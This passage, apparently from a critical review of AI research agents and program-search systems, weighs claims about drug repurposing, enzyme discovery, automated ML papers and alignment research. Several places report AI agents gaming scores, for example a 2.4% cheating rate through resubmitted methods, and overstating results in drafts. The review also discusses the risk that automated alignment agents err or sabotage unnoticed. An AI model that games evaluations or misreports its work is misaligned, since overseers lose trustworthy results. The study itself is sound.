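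The same filtering affects a larger review of Co-Scientist's drug-repurposing proposals. Nine cancer and blood specialists read 78 proposals, written in the format of a US grant application, and mostly gave them high marks. But a clinician had already removed those that looked implausible or unlikely to reach patients.

### Liver fibrosis

The liver experiment was a search for new drug targets in fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Co-Scientist proposed epigenetic modifiers, proteins that change a gene's activity without changing its DNA sequence. Experts selected three of the top-ranked targets, and the team tested drugs that act on them in liver organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from human cells.

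Drugs for two of the three targets significantly reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is already approved in the US as a cancer treatment, so doctors know a good deal about its safety. An organoid is closer to a real organ than a layer of cancer cells is, but it has no blood supply or immune system. As with leukaemia, we can't conclude much from two successes out of three until someone measures how often experts succeed on their own.

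### The antibiotic resistance hypothesis

The third biomedical result is the best known, and the only one of the three in which the experiments came first. José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), which are stretches of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs could turn up in several species.

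The Imperial group had found an answer but hadn't published it. A phage, a virus that infects bacteria, uses its tail to attach to its host. The group's experiments indicated that cf-PICIs use tails from many different phages, and so reach bacteria they couldn't enter with a single kind of tail. The team gave Co-Scientist the question and a little background. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with a variety of phage tails to widen their range of hosts.

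The dispute is over how much of this answer was already in the literature. Penadés's group had reported in 2023 that cf-PICIs make their own protein shells and take their tails from phages. Tails largely determine which bacteria a phage can infect, so a well-informed reader could infer the new hypothesis in one step, that cf-PICIs can enter different hosts by taking tails from different phages. On this view, Co-Scientist combined published facts, which is useful but much less than an independent discovery.

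Gottweis and colleagues stress that Co-Scientist received minimal background and that its answer precisely matched an unpublished finding. They describe the result as recapitulating a breakthrough, and see combining scattered information into a hypothesis as part of the system's purpose. This is reasonable, because scientists often make discoveries this way too. The inference may also look easier now than it did before anyone had made it.

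Both sides could be right about what happened, but the critics have the better case about what the result proves. The researchers already knew that their question had an answer and was worth asking. One success on such a question can't show how often Co-Scientist would answer an open question correctly, or how many wrong answers a laboratory would have to test first. A fairer test would use many unpublished findings from different groups and count the failures as well.

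### Robin and Kosmos

Co-Scientist stops at the hypothesis, but Robin, built by the research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses experimental results and uses them to propose the next round of experiments. *Nature* published the papers on the two systems on the same day. According to Nature Asia, Robin runs on general models from two companies, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

Robin was tested mainly on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Cells behind the retina normally clear away worn-out material by engulfing it. *Robin* (2025) describes how the system suggested making these cells engulf more, and proposed drugs that block an enzyme called ROCK. Robin then used data from laboratory tests to suggest further compounds. Of all the compounds tested, ripasudil increased the engulfing most.

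Robin also proposed follow-up experiments to find out how the effect works, and these pointed to possible new drug targets. Its data-analysis agent, Finch, worked on cell measurements and gene activity. According to Clinical Laboratory International, human analysts with the same raw data confirmed Finch's conclusions. This check was useful because a mistake in the analysis would have sent the next round of experiments in the wrong direction. But Finch relied heavily on expert instructions to give reliable results, so Robin still needed people who understood the data.

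The only novelty FutureHouse claims is that Robin proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form of the disease because of their effect on engulfing. Other researchers had already suggested these drugs for the wet form and for other eye disorders. Like the resistance hypothesis, the proposal combines known ideas in a new way, although here the prediction came before the experiment. Nobody has yet shown that ripasudil helps people with the dry form, and Nature Asia notes that it would first need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

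The two systems also differ in what outsiders can check. FutureHouse has released Robin's components. Google hasn't released Co-Scientist's full source code, though it has published the instructions for the agents and an outline of the program. Google is offering individual researchers access to an experimental version and has given some companies and the US national laboratories a preview.

Kosmos, another research agent, writes reports that combine data analysis with reading the literature. Checking only whether a report's main idea works would miss errors in the rest, so *Kosmos* (2025) had evaluators judge individual statements as supported, refuted or unsure. The standard of proof depended on the type of statement:

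- For a claim based on data, the evaluator wrote a fresh analysis and looked for the same central finding, although the exact numbers didn't have to match.
- For a claim about the literature, the evaluator looked for papers that supported it.
- For an interpretation, the evaluator read only the report and judged whether its conclusion followed from the results described there.

This is more informative than a single score, but "supported" means something different in each test. Repeating an analysis can expose a mistake in the original calculation, but an evaluator who reads an interpretation in context could approve a reasonable conclusion drawn from a faulty result. The literature test counts a claim as refuted if the literature doesn't support it, which could penalise a correct idea that is too new to have support. None of the three tests measures whether a statement is important.

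Google has since begun connecting Co-Scientist to laboratory equipment. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) linked it to a partly automated chemical reactor and had it design a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin layered materials. The reactor produced a layered material that shares key structural features with MXenes. This is encouraging, but a similar structure doesn't establish that the product is the intended material, a distinction that mattered in the A-Lab dispute.

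### The enzyme system announced by Anthropic

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. The company wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Within days, a biologist in Copenhagen said that his group had already found the same thing.

Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a large database of DNA sequences for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They narrowed these to 3,500, and then to the 20 that looked most interesting.

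One agent found a series of short repeated sequences in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria, beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. The pattern resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme. Anthropic said only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the wider system, including the repeats and an extra protein, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Human scientists ran the laboratory experiments. The first results suggest that ART might be programmable, like CRISPR, but nobody knows what it does, and the work hasn't been peer reviewed.

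Some biologists objected to calling this a discovery. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, quotes no one in favour of the stronger claim. It describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often easier than working out what it does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. But in remarks that Anthropic released, the CRISPR pioneer Feng Zhang called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating.

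The critics are right that ART isn't yet a gene-editing tool and doesn't yet explain anything. But noticing an unknown pattern can still be a discovery, and CRISPR was first noticed as a strange repeat in bacterial DNA. Calling ART a "candidate system of unknown function" would have been accurate and would probably have drawn less criticism.

The dispute over credit is more serious. Mario Rodríguez Mestre had used Claude extensively for his recently completed doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says that his unpublished work describes the same viral signatures and that the two results are "essentially the same finding". His group had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its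 own?* (2026).

Mestre wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from those conversations. Anthropic denies it. Its account of the search offers another explanation, which is that the pattern was in the database and anyone who looked in the right place could have found it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a team at Stanford University had independently described a similar but distinct system, which makes it more plausible that several groups could reach similar results separately.

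Mestre's group may well have found the system first. Anthropic could have been honestly unaware of this, because the agents couldn't find an unpublished result by searching the literature. Whether information from Mestre's chats reached Anthropic's researchers or the model they used is a separate question. The similarity between the findings doesn't answer this, because independent discovery would also produce similar findings. An outside reviewer would need to examine the agents' records, the model's training data and who had access to the conversations.

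Mestre has said that he will stop using Claude. Other scientists face the same choice when deciding whether to enter an unpublished idea into a model whose developer also does research in their field.

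## Machine learning research done end to end by agents

With Co-Scientist, Robin and Anthropic's search for enzymes, people still had to do laboratory work to find out whether an idea was right. In machine learning, an experiment is a program that trains a model, and its result is a number, such as the share of test questions the model answers correctly. An agent that can write and run code can therefore, in principle, get from an idea to a finished paper entirely on a computer. Ding and colleagues centred their survey on this field because outsiders can inspect the code, the runs and the write-up afterwards.

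Researchers had automated parts of this work long before language models could write code. Auto-WEKA, from 2013, chose a learning algorithm and its settings together, and later programs searched for good neural network designs. People fixed the options and the score in advance, so it was easy to tell whether a search had succeeded. Writing a paper also means choosing a question worth asking, deciding what evidence would answer it, and noticing when the answer is uninteresting, none of which has a reliable automatic score.

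### The AI Scientist, from idea to review

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released The AI Scientist with university collaborators in 2024 and a second version in 2025. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in March 2026, covers both versions and presents The AI Scientist as the first system to cover the whole path from idea to reviewed manuscript.

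The first version starts from a human-written code template, such as a script that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. A general language model proposes variations on the template and adds them to an archive. It gives each one a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan, and scores out of 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility.

The system then checks whether each idea is new. It queries Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, for up to ten rounds, refining its search each time, and discards ideas that are too close to published work. This only catches overlap that the queries turn up, so an idea published years ago under a different name could easily get through.

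The system then plans up to five experiments and runs them in order, using a coding assistant called Aider to edit the template. If a script crashes, Aider gets the error message and tries again, up to four times. Each experiment can run for at most two hours. The model records the results in a journal, which it uses to plan later experiments and write the paper.

The model writes the paper by filling in a blank conference template section by section. It searches the literature for up to 20 more rounds to find references, and must justify in writing each one it adds.

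Finally, an Automated Reviewer built on OpenAI's o4-mini reads the manuscript. It produces five independent reviews using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and then a further call to the model combines them into a decision. Yamada and colleagues tested it on real papers submitted to ICLR, another leading conference, and compared it with an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers:

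| | Automated Reviewer (ICLR 2025) | Human committee (NeurIPS 2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected papers it would have accepted | 52% | 17% |
| Accepted papers it would have rejected | 17% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

Balanced accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two error rates. Yamada and colleagues conclude from it that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people. But the Automated Reviewer errs towards accepting papers, whereas people err towards rejecting them, and it would have accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. That is a serious flaw in a tool for judging machine-written papers, where the main worry is bad work that looks respectable.

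Yamada and colleagues used the same reviewer to show that papers improve when The AI Scientist runs on newer models or gets more computing time. This trend may well be real, because a lenient reviewer can still rank papers in the right order. Their claim that recent papers come close to the standard of a conference workshop is harder to trust, because it depends on how strict the reviewer is.

### The tree search in the second version

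The first version followed one line of experiments, so a poor early choice affected everything after it. The second version writes its own starting code and keeps many lines of experiments open at once. It uses three general models. OpenAI's o3 proposes ideas and criticises code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 writes the code, and OpenAI's GPT-4o looks at the plots.

The work passes through four stages: getting a basic version running, tuning its settings, carrying out the main experiments, and running ablations, which remove or change one component at a time to see how much it mattered. Each stage grows a tree in which every node is one experiment, with its script, results and plots. Roughly, it works like this:

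```
repeat until the stage ends:
    pick several nodes: sometimes a failed one, otherwise a promising one
    for each, write a new script that repairs or improves on it
    run the new scripts in parallel; mark any that crash as failed
    draw plots; mark a node as failed if GPT-4o finds a fault in them
start the next stage from the best node
```

Some nodes repeat an experiment with different random seeds so that the paper can report an average and a spread instead of a single, possibly lucky result. A complete project takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

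GPT-4o selects the nodes that look promising based on their scores, training curves and plot quality. The tree gives the system more attempts, but a language model still makes most of the choices. A script that tests the wrong thing can survive to the end if it runs without errors, whereas a crash is an unambiguous failure.

### Three papers at a workshop

Sakana's team submitted three AI-generated papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" to see how human reviewers would judge them. The conference leadership and the workshop organisers had agreed to the test. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones.

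One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it as planned because the field had no agreed rules for publishing research done by agents. The other two papers fell short of the standard for acceptance.

The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. It also specialised in negative results, and the successful paper reported one. That probably helped, since an agent will find it easier to document an idea that didn't work than to invent one that does. When Sakana's researchers reviewed the three papers themselves, they judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference.

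People also did some of the selecting. The team kept the most promising outputs at each stage and chose the final three by whether they fitted the theme, whether the code ran and implemented the idea, and whether the formatting was correct. Yamada and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others and at greater cost. They're right that the filtering doesn't change who wrote the papers, and nobody edited the ideas, code or text. However, the success rate of one in three applies only to papers that experts had already picked out, and the rate for unfiltered papers was presumably lower.

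### The Agentic Scientist

Sakana's newest system leaves the programming to ready-made coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as a layer of control code that organises these agents' work into a research project.

A project begins with a program to improve and a second program that scores each attempt. Several workers then explore in parallel. In each cycle, one agent reads the earlier results and writes down a hypothesis, a plan and a checklist of conditions that a valid test must meet. A second agent writes the code and tests it against the checklist. The first agent isn't allowed to run experiments, which keeps the prediction separate from the evidence. The worker then shares its conclusions with the others.

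When the search ends, the system runs ablations on the best program and drafts a paper, with a map that links each claim to the result that supports it. Another agent looks for claims in the draft that go beyond the data.

Sakana's researchers used a development version to produce a paper on error diffusion, an old method for training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard technique for working out how to adjust each weight. The main ALIFE 2026 conference, rather than a workshop, accepted the paper as a talk after one strong accept, one weak accept and one weak reject. The paper was a joint effort, though. People chose the topic, the benchmarks and the first checklist, and extended the method from image recognition to control tasks.

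Lange and colleagues edited the manuscript more than their phrase "limited human edits" suggests. Before submission, they added text equal to 17.5% of the manuscript's length and deleted 10.7%. After the reviews, they added another 32.8% and deleted 15.6%. Some edits changed the findings. Where the agent had claimed that its method significantly outperformed the standard one, the researchers wrote that the two were on a par. They also removed references that didn't support the sentences citing them.

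### Does the model or the scaffold matter more?

The Agentic Scientist can run on different models and coding agents, so it can be used to study how much each part of a system contributes to the results. According to its abstract, reliable autonomy depends on the scaffold's orchestration layer as well as the base model. The experiments provide much stronger evidence for the role of the base model than for that of the orchestration layer.

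Lange and colleagues ran 70 projects, testing 14 combinations of model and coding agent on five research tasks. Each project produced a paper, which the Automated Reviewer scored. Newer models generally earned higher scores. Running the same model in a different coding agent made little difference, and no coding agent was consistently best. OpenCode, for example, ranked last with GPT-5.6 Sol and first with Claude Opus 5. Models also did not consistently score higher in their own developer's coding agent.

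The measure is rough. Across the 70 projects, the correlation between the final program's performance and the paper's score was 0.44, so performance accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in scores. The rest may reflect the writing, the choice of experiments or noise.

All 70 projects used the same orchestration, so they can't show what it adds. Lange and colleagues tested that on another task, in which the agents improved a program that trains a small language model to solve mathematics problems. Orchestration saved time on this task. Two workers reached a single worker's best score in less than half the time, though four did no better than two. Letting workers share what they had learned also made the search faster, but the difference in final scores wasn't statistically significant over three runs. None of these tests compared the full system with a plain coding agent on the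 same budget, which would have been the most direct test of the claim in the abstract.

The best program raised the small model's accuracy on unseen problems from 47.8% to 68.0%. The agents achieved this by combining already published refinements, such as better ways to weight long answers in Group Relative Policy Optimization. The result would be useful to an engineer but has too little novelty for a strong paper.

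Other work gives the scaffold more credit. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) had agents choose training data for a model. With an open-ended prompt, the agents ran experiments competently and improved their scores, but kept making small local changes. The study then tested stricter instructions. In one version, before changing anything, an agent had to write down an observation, a hypothesis, the effect it expected and the smallest change that would test it. The study concludes that such scaffolds turn execution into exploration. This fits with Sakana's results if the useful part of a scaffold is the discipline it imposes and the choice of coding agent matters little.

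Comparing whole systems can't show whether the model or the scaffold explains a difference in performance, because the two usually change together. *Scientist World* (2026), which evaluates models from seven companies including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, treats each model and its scaffold as one unit. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real machine learning research repositories, has a better design for separating the two because it uses two models and two scaffolds. However, its models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, are now well behind the frontier.

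### Two unpublished questions

Most tests of research agents use either an automatic score or peer review. RE-Bench, for instance, sets seven research engineering problems and scores the solutions automatically, and MLE-Bench enters agents in 75 past data science competitions. An agent can do very well on these benchmarks without deciding what to study. Peer review assesses the whole research project, but its decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A company can also submit many machine-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

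Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried a third method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to review its work. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

The research questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when a tabular model's input data no longer resemble the data it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model calls, additional GPU credit and full web access. It ran on OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold.

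The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. They overcame every technical obstacle except one bug in OpenClaw, which the researchers patched. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve of their collaborators beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered the question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck on ones they couldn't fix.

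The papers were poor. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the authors gave the personas paper a 2 and the tables paper a 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the tables paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they failed, concluded that no such signal could work.

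Both reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were sensible and close to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, dropped them when the results were weak, and moved on to something less interesting. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the tables project, it rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days documenting the failure.

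The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers many times, and their own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. These reviews raised most of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than designing a better experiment. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

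Few people could write a NeurIPS paper in six days either, so the rejections alone don't prove much. The unspent money and the early decisions are stronger evidence, because they suggest a longer deadline wouldn't have helped. Kirgis and colleagues concede that the instructions may have contributed, since the agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had nothing worth publishing.

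To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, the team repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. This agent found a real dataset, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to the data. But it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. According to Kirgis and colleagues, its paper again lacked a new contribution.

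The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The core team discloses that several of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and it has released the reviews and other records for outsiders to judge. Still, the specific complaints don't look like prejudice, since the AI reviewers made many of the same ones. The result is good evidence about Opus 4.8 and weaker evidence about the models released since. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. They had been unable to use Fable 5 because Anthropic deliberately limits its abilities in frontier AI research.

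### Automated alignment researchers

Agents do much better when people have already decided what counts as success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Opus 4.8, the same model that failed the shadow evaluations, to make other models behave better. Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. The study, from Anthropic and its fellows programme, covers ten ways in which models go wrong:

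- giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with disguised harmful requests
- obeying instructions hidden in documents
- seeking power
- deceiving people
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- gaming the measure of a task
- hiding uncertainty

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. They could read one another's results but weren't allowed to train on the benchmarks or copy answers from a stronger model.

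The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closes on each benchmark b:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.60 and the trained one 0.80, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so they couldn't score well by exploiting one easy test. A method that closes 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 0.43 but a geometric mean of 0.33, and a method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall. The evaluator also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

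The best-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen, which is solid evidence that they found real improvements. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The comparison with people is much weaker. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average and had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

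But the people submitted one idea each time and never saw a score, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. With that many attempts, some will score well partly by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both closed some of the gap and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had very little to beat. Chen and colleagues say they don't regard this as a direct comparison, but their abstract omits that caveat and reports that the human methods underperform.

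Chen and colleagues also compared 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. People had already supplied most of the guidance by choosing the failures, building the benchmarks and writing the rules, though the abstract suggests that agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. The agents also began with a survey of published human research and stuck closely to it. For example, 98% of their methods for addressing the tendency to give in to users were versions of one existing approach. A separate check found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

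The methods could still be very useful. The study's human participants earned $150 an hour, while an agent costs about $4 an hour in model calls, not including the graphics processor. At that price, a laboratory can try hundreds of ideas and have people examine the best few.

It is doubtful how far this extends to the rest of alignment research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of that research consists of fuzzy tasks whose results people can't easily check. Even agents that aren't trying to sabotage the work could make systematic errors in such tasks that neither they nor their supervisors notice, and a company could then be confident that an unsafe model was safe. Chen and colleagues accept this point and chose their ten failures partly because good benchmarks already existed.

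### What the companies claim about their own research

AI companies say their models are already speeding up their research. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document OpenAI published about GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mention this. Helping to train a model could mean anything from fixing scripts to designing the method, and the time saved is hard to know because it depends on how long people would have taken without help.

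Anthropic's June post *When AI Builds Itself* made a broader case. One piece of evidence was that Claude succeeds more and more often at open-ended coding sessions. A language model judged which sessions had succeeded, which is a reasonable way to handle large numbers of them but may overstate the results. In the shadow evaluations, the agents' own reviewers mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright.

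In an experiment that is easier to assess, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

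That's impressive for so little data. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, which covered only the ten failures. A publicly released model has to behave well in many situations that the audit leaves out. The experiment also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

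## Agents that write new scientific software and models

The agents in Chen and colleagues' alignment study wrote training methods, scored them and built on the ones that worked. Program search uses the same approach to produce scientific software, including bespoke models. Biomni calls bespoke tools that people wrote, such as DiffDock, whereas in program search a general language model writes the bespoke tool, which scientists can then run without the general model.

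### How program search works

The user supplies instructions, a starting program and a verifier that scores each attempt, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026). The search then repeats a short loop:

```
pool = [starting program and its score]
while budget remains:
    parents = pick(pool)                  # mostly high scorers
    child = model(instructions, parents)  # write a changed version
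    if child runs correctly:
        add child and verifier(child) to pool
        drop the weaker programs
return the best program in pool
```

Suppose the task is to forecast next week's hospital admissions, and the starting program just repeats this week's number. The model might rewrite it to average the last three weeks. The verifier runs the new version on past data, and if the error is smaller, the new version stays in the pool for the model to improve further. Only the error determines whether a program stays, however persuasive the model's explanation of it is. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection.

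A search that keeps only the highest-scoring programs can get stuck on variations of one early success. Some systems therefore run several separate pools of programs, called islands. Others use MAP-Elites, which groups programs by features such as length and keeps the best in each group. A short program can then be kept even when longer ones score higher, and it may be a better starting point.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

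DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, had a language model rewrite short pieces of code. It needed a huge number of attempts, going through two million programs for one mathematical object, called an admissible set. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, puts the cloud computing cost of that search at $800 to $1,400. Ding and colleagues count FunSearch among the clearest successes of the language-model era, because an automatic check decided which results to accept.

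AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole codebases in several programming languages. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) present it as a way to make general models much better at hard tasks such as open scientific problems. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers) that uses 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The school method needs 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method, which multiplies 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, needs 49 when applied twice to the 4×4 case.

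Saving one multiplication matters more for large matrices, because a program can treat a large matrix as a 4×4 grid of smaller matrices and split those in the same way. Multiplying matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes six rounds of splitting, which requires 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, or about 12% fewer. The saving in time could be smaller, since computers also have to do additions and move data.

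AlphaEvolve redesigned much of a numerical search program over 15 rounds of changes, and that program then found new matrix multiplication methods (Google DeepMind, 2025). DeepMind had already built a specialised system, AlphaTensor, for the same problem. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* reports that the general-purpose system went beyond AlphaTensor and improved on the best known results for 14 matrix multiplication problems.

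The method doesn't depend on Google's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

### ERA and the single-cell leaderboard

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) applies program search to scientific data analysis (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*). ERA arranges the programs in a tree, much as the second version of The AI Scientist does with experiments, and divides its attempts between promising branches and less explored ones. Users can add research ideas, such as a summary of a published method, to the model's instructions.

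One test of ERA used data from single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity in individual cells. Data from different laboratories differ partly because the laboratories handle samples differently, and biologists want to remove those differences without erasing biological ones. Nearly 300 tools exist for this. On a public leaderboard that combines 13 measures, ERA's best program scored 14% higher than ComBat, the best published method. ERA developed its programs on a separate dataset, so it hadn't simply fitted them to the leaderboard.

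The winning program combined two existing methods. ERA started from BBKNN, which links similar cells across batches, and at attempt 429 it added a step that first corrects the data with ComBat. Aygün and colleagues then edited the code by hand and confirmed that this step was essential. Anyone in the field could have tried the combination, but testing hundreds of such changes by hand would take a very long time.

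They then had ERA systematically combine pairs of methods. Of the 55 combinations, 29 beat every published method on the leaderboard. Only one of 12 ideas from Co-Scientist succeeded. That is a small sample from one problem, but it fits with how weak the evidence is that Co-Scientist can identify which of its new ideas are correct.

ERA also wrote models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the US. Their average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the combined forecast that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention coordinates. But ERA had an advantage, because Aygün and colleagues ran the comparison on a season that had mostly passed, whereas the official forecasters had to make their predictions in advance.

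### The Little Scientist's hypotheses

Unlike AlphaEvolve and ERA, the Little Scientist requires its agent to predict what each change will do. The independent researcher Travis Smith built it on the general model GLM-4.7. Before each change, the agent must write down a hypothesis and the range in which it expects the new score to fall. It then writes the code, tests it and compares the result with the prediction. If progress stops, a second agent starts with an assumption to challenge and an analogy from another field, such as architecture, but without the record of past experiments.

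The system's main product is DALE, a program that finds DNA motifs. Many proteins that control genes attach to short, similar stretches of DNA, and a motif is the pattern those stretches share. DALE looks for short sequences that are either very common or spread across many longer sequences, then refines each one into a table of how likely each DNA letter is at each position. Smith tested how well the motifs distinguished real binding regions from shuffled DNA for 132 proteins. DALE's average score was 0.842, compared with 0.803 for the standard tool STREME and 0.5 for chance, and DALE ran 11 times faster than STREME.

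The lead seems real, because the gap is almost the same (0.837 to 0.797) without the 15 proteins on which the agent had received feedback during development. However, STREME's top motif matched one in a reference database, by a strict standard, for 62% of the proteins tested, compared with 50% for DALE. Smith attributes this to STREME's tendency to find longer motifs.

Techno-Science also reported that Delta V, a strategy that combines existing models, ranked first on all five official measures of ProteinGym, a benchmark for predicting how mutations affect proteins. The updated version of Smith's paper doesn't report this ranking and only links to Delta V's code, so the claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

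Smith's update also changes what the DALE result means. Smith compared ten versions of the system, most with part of the procedure removed, with independent attempts by the same model. Smith ran each version ten times, with at least 15 scored attempts per run. The agents practised on 15 synthetic datasets, and Smith later scored their programs on 53 real ones.

| Version | Average practice score after 15 attempts | Best program's score on real data | Tokens used |
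|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions and the last attempt | 0.890 | 0.874 | 6.9 million |
| 15 independent attempts | 0.846 | 0.876 | about 15 million |
| Full hypothesis-and-prediction procedure | 0.794 | 0.877 | 111 million |

The full procedure had the worst practice score and used the most tokens. The differences almost disappeared on real data, but Smith picked the best programs after seeing their real-data scores. The column therefore shows the score each approach could reach, rather than the score a user would have got by choosing programs on their practice scores. The entry for independent attempts is also the best of 197 programs rather than 15.

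Making predictions brought no measurable benefit. A version without them scored 0.843, but ten runs per version were too few to reliably detect a difference of that size. The predictions were also poor. Depending on the version, the actual score fell inside the predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, and the agents didn't get better at predicting during a run.

Smith tested one model on one problem, which is too little to support the conclusion that automated research consists of sampling, selecting and remixing what a model already absorbed in training. ERA's tree search beat the best of 1,000 separate model calls on a set of data science competitions, so building on earlier programs can help. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* found that agents explored better when they had to state a hypothesis and an expected effect. Still, Smith's results are a good reason to compare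 any elaborate scaffold with repeated sampling on the same budget.

### The AI co-mathematician

A proof has no score that can rise gradually, for example from 0.80 to 0.84. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that a mathematical discovery made with AI needs either a computer-checkable proof or an expert to certify that it is correct. Google's AI co-mathematician relies on an expert, after AI reviewers have checked the work.

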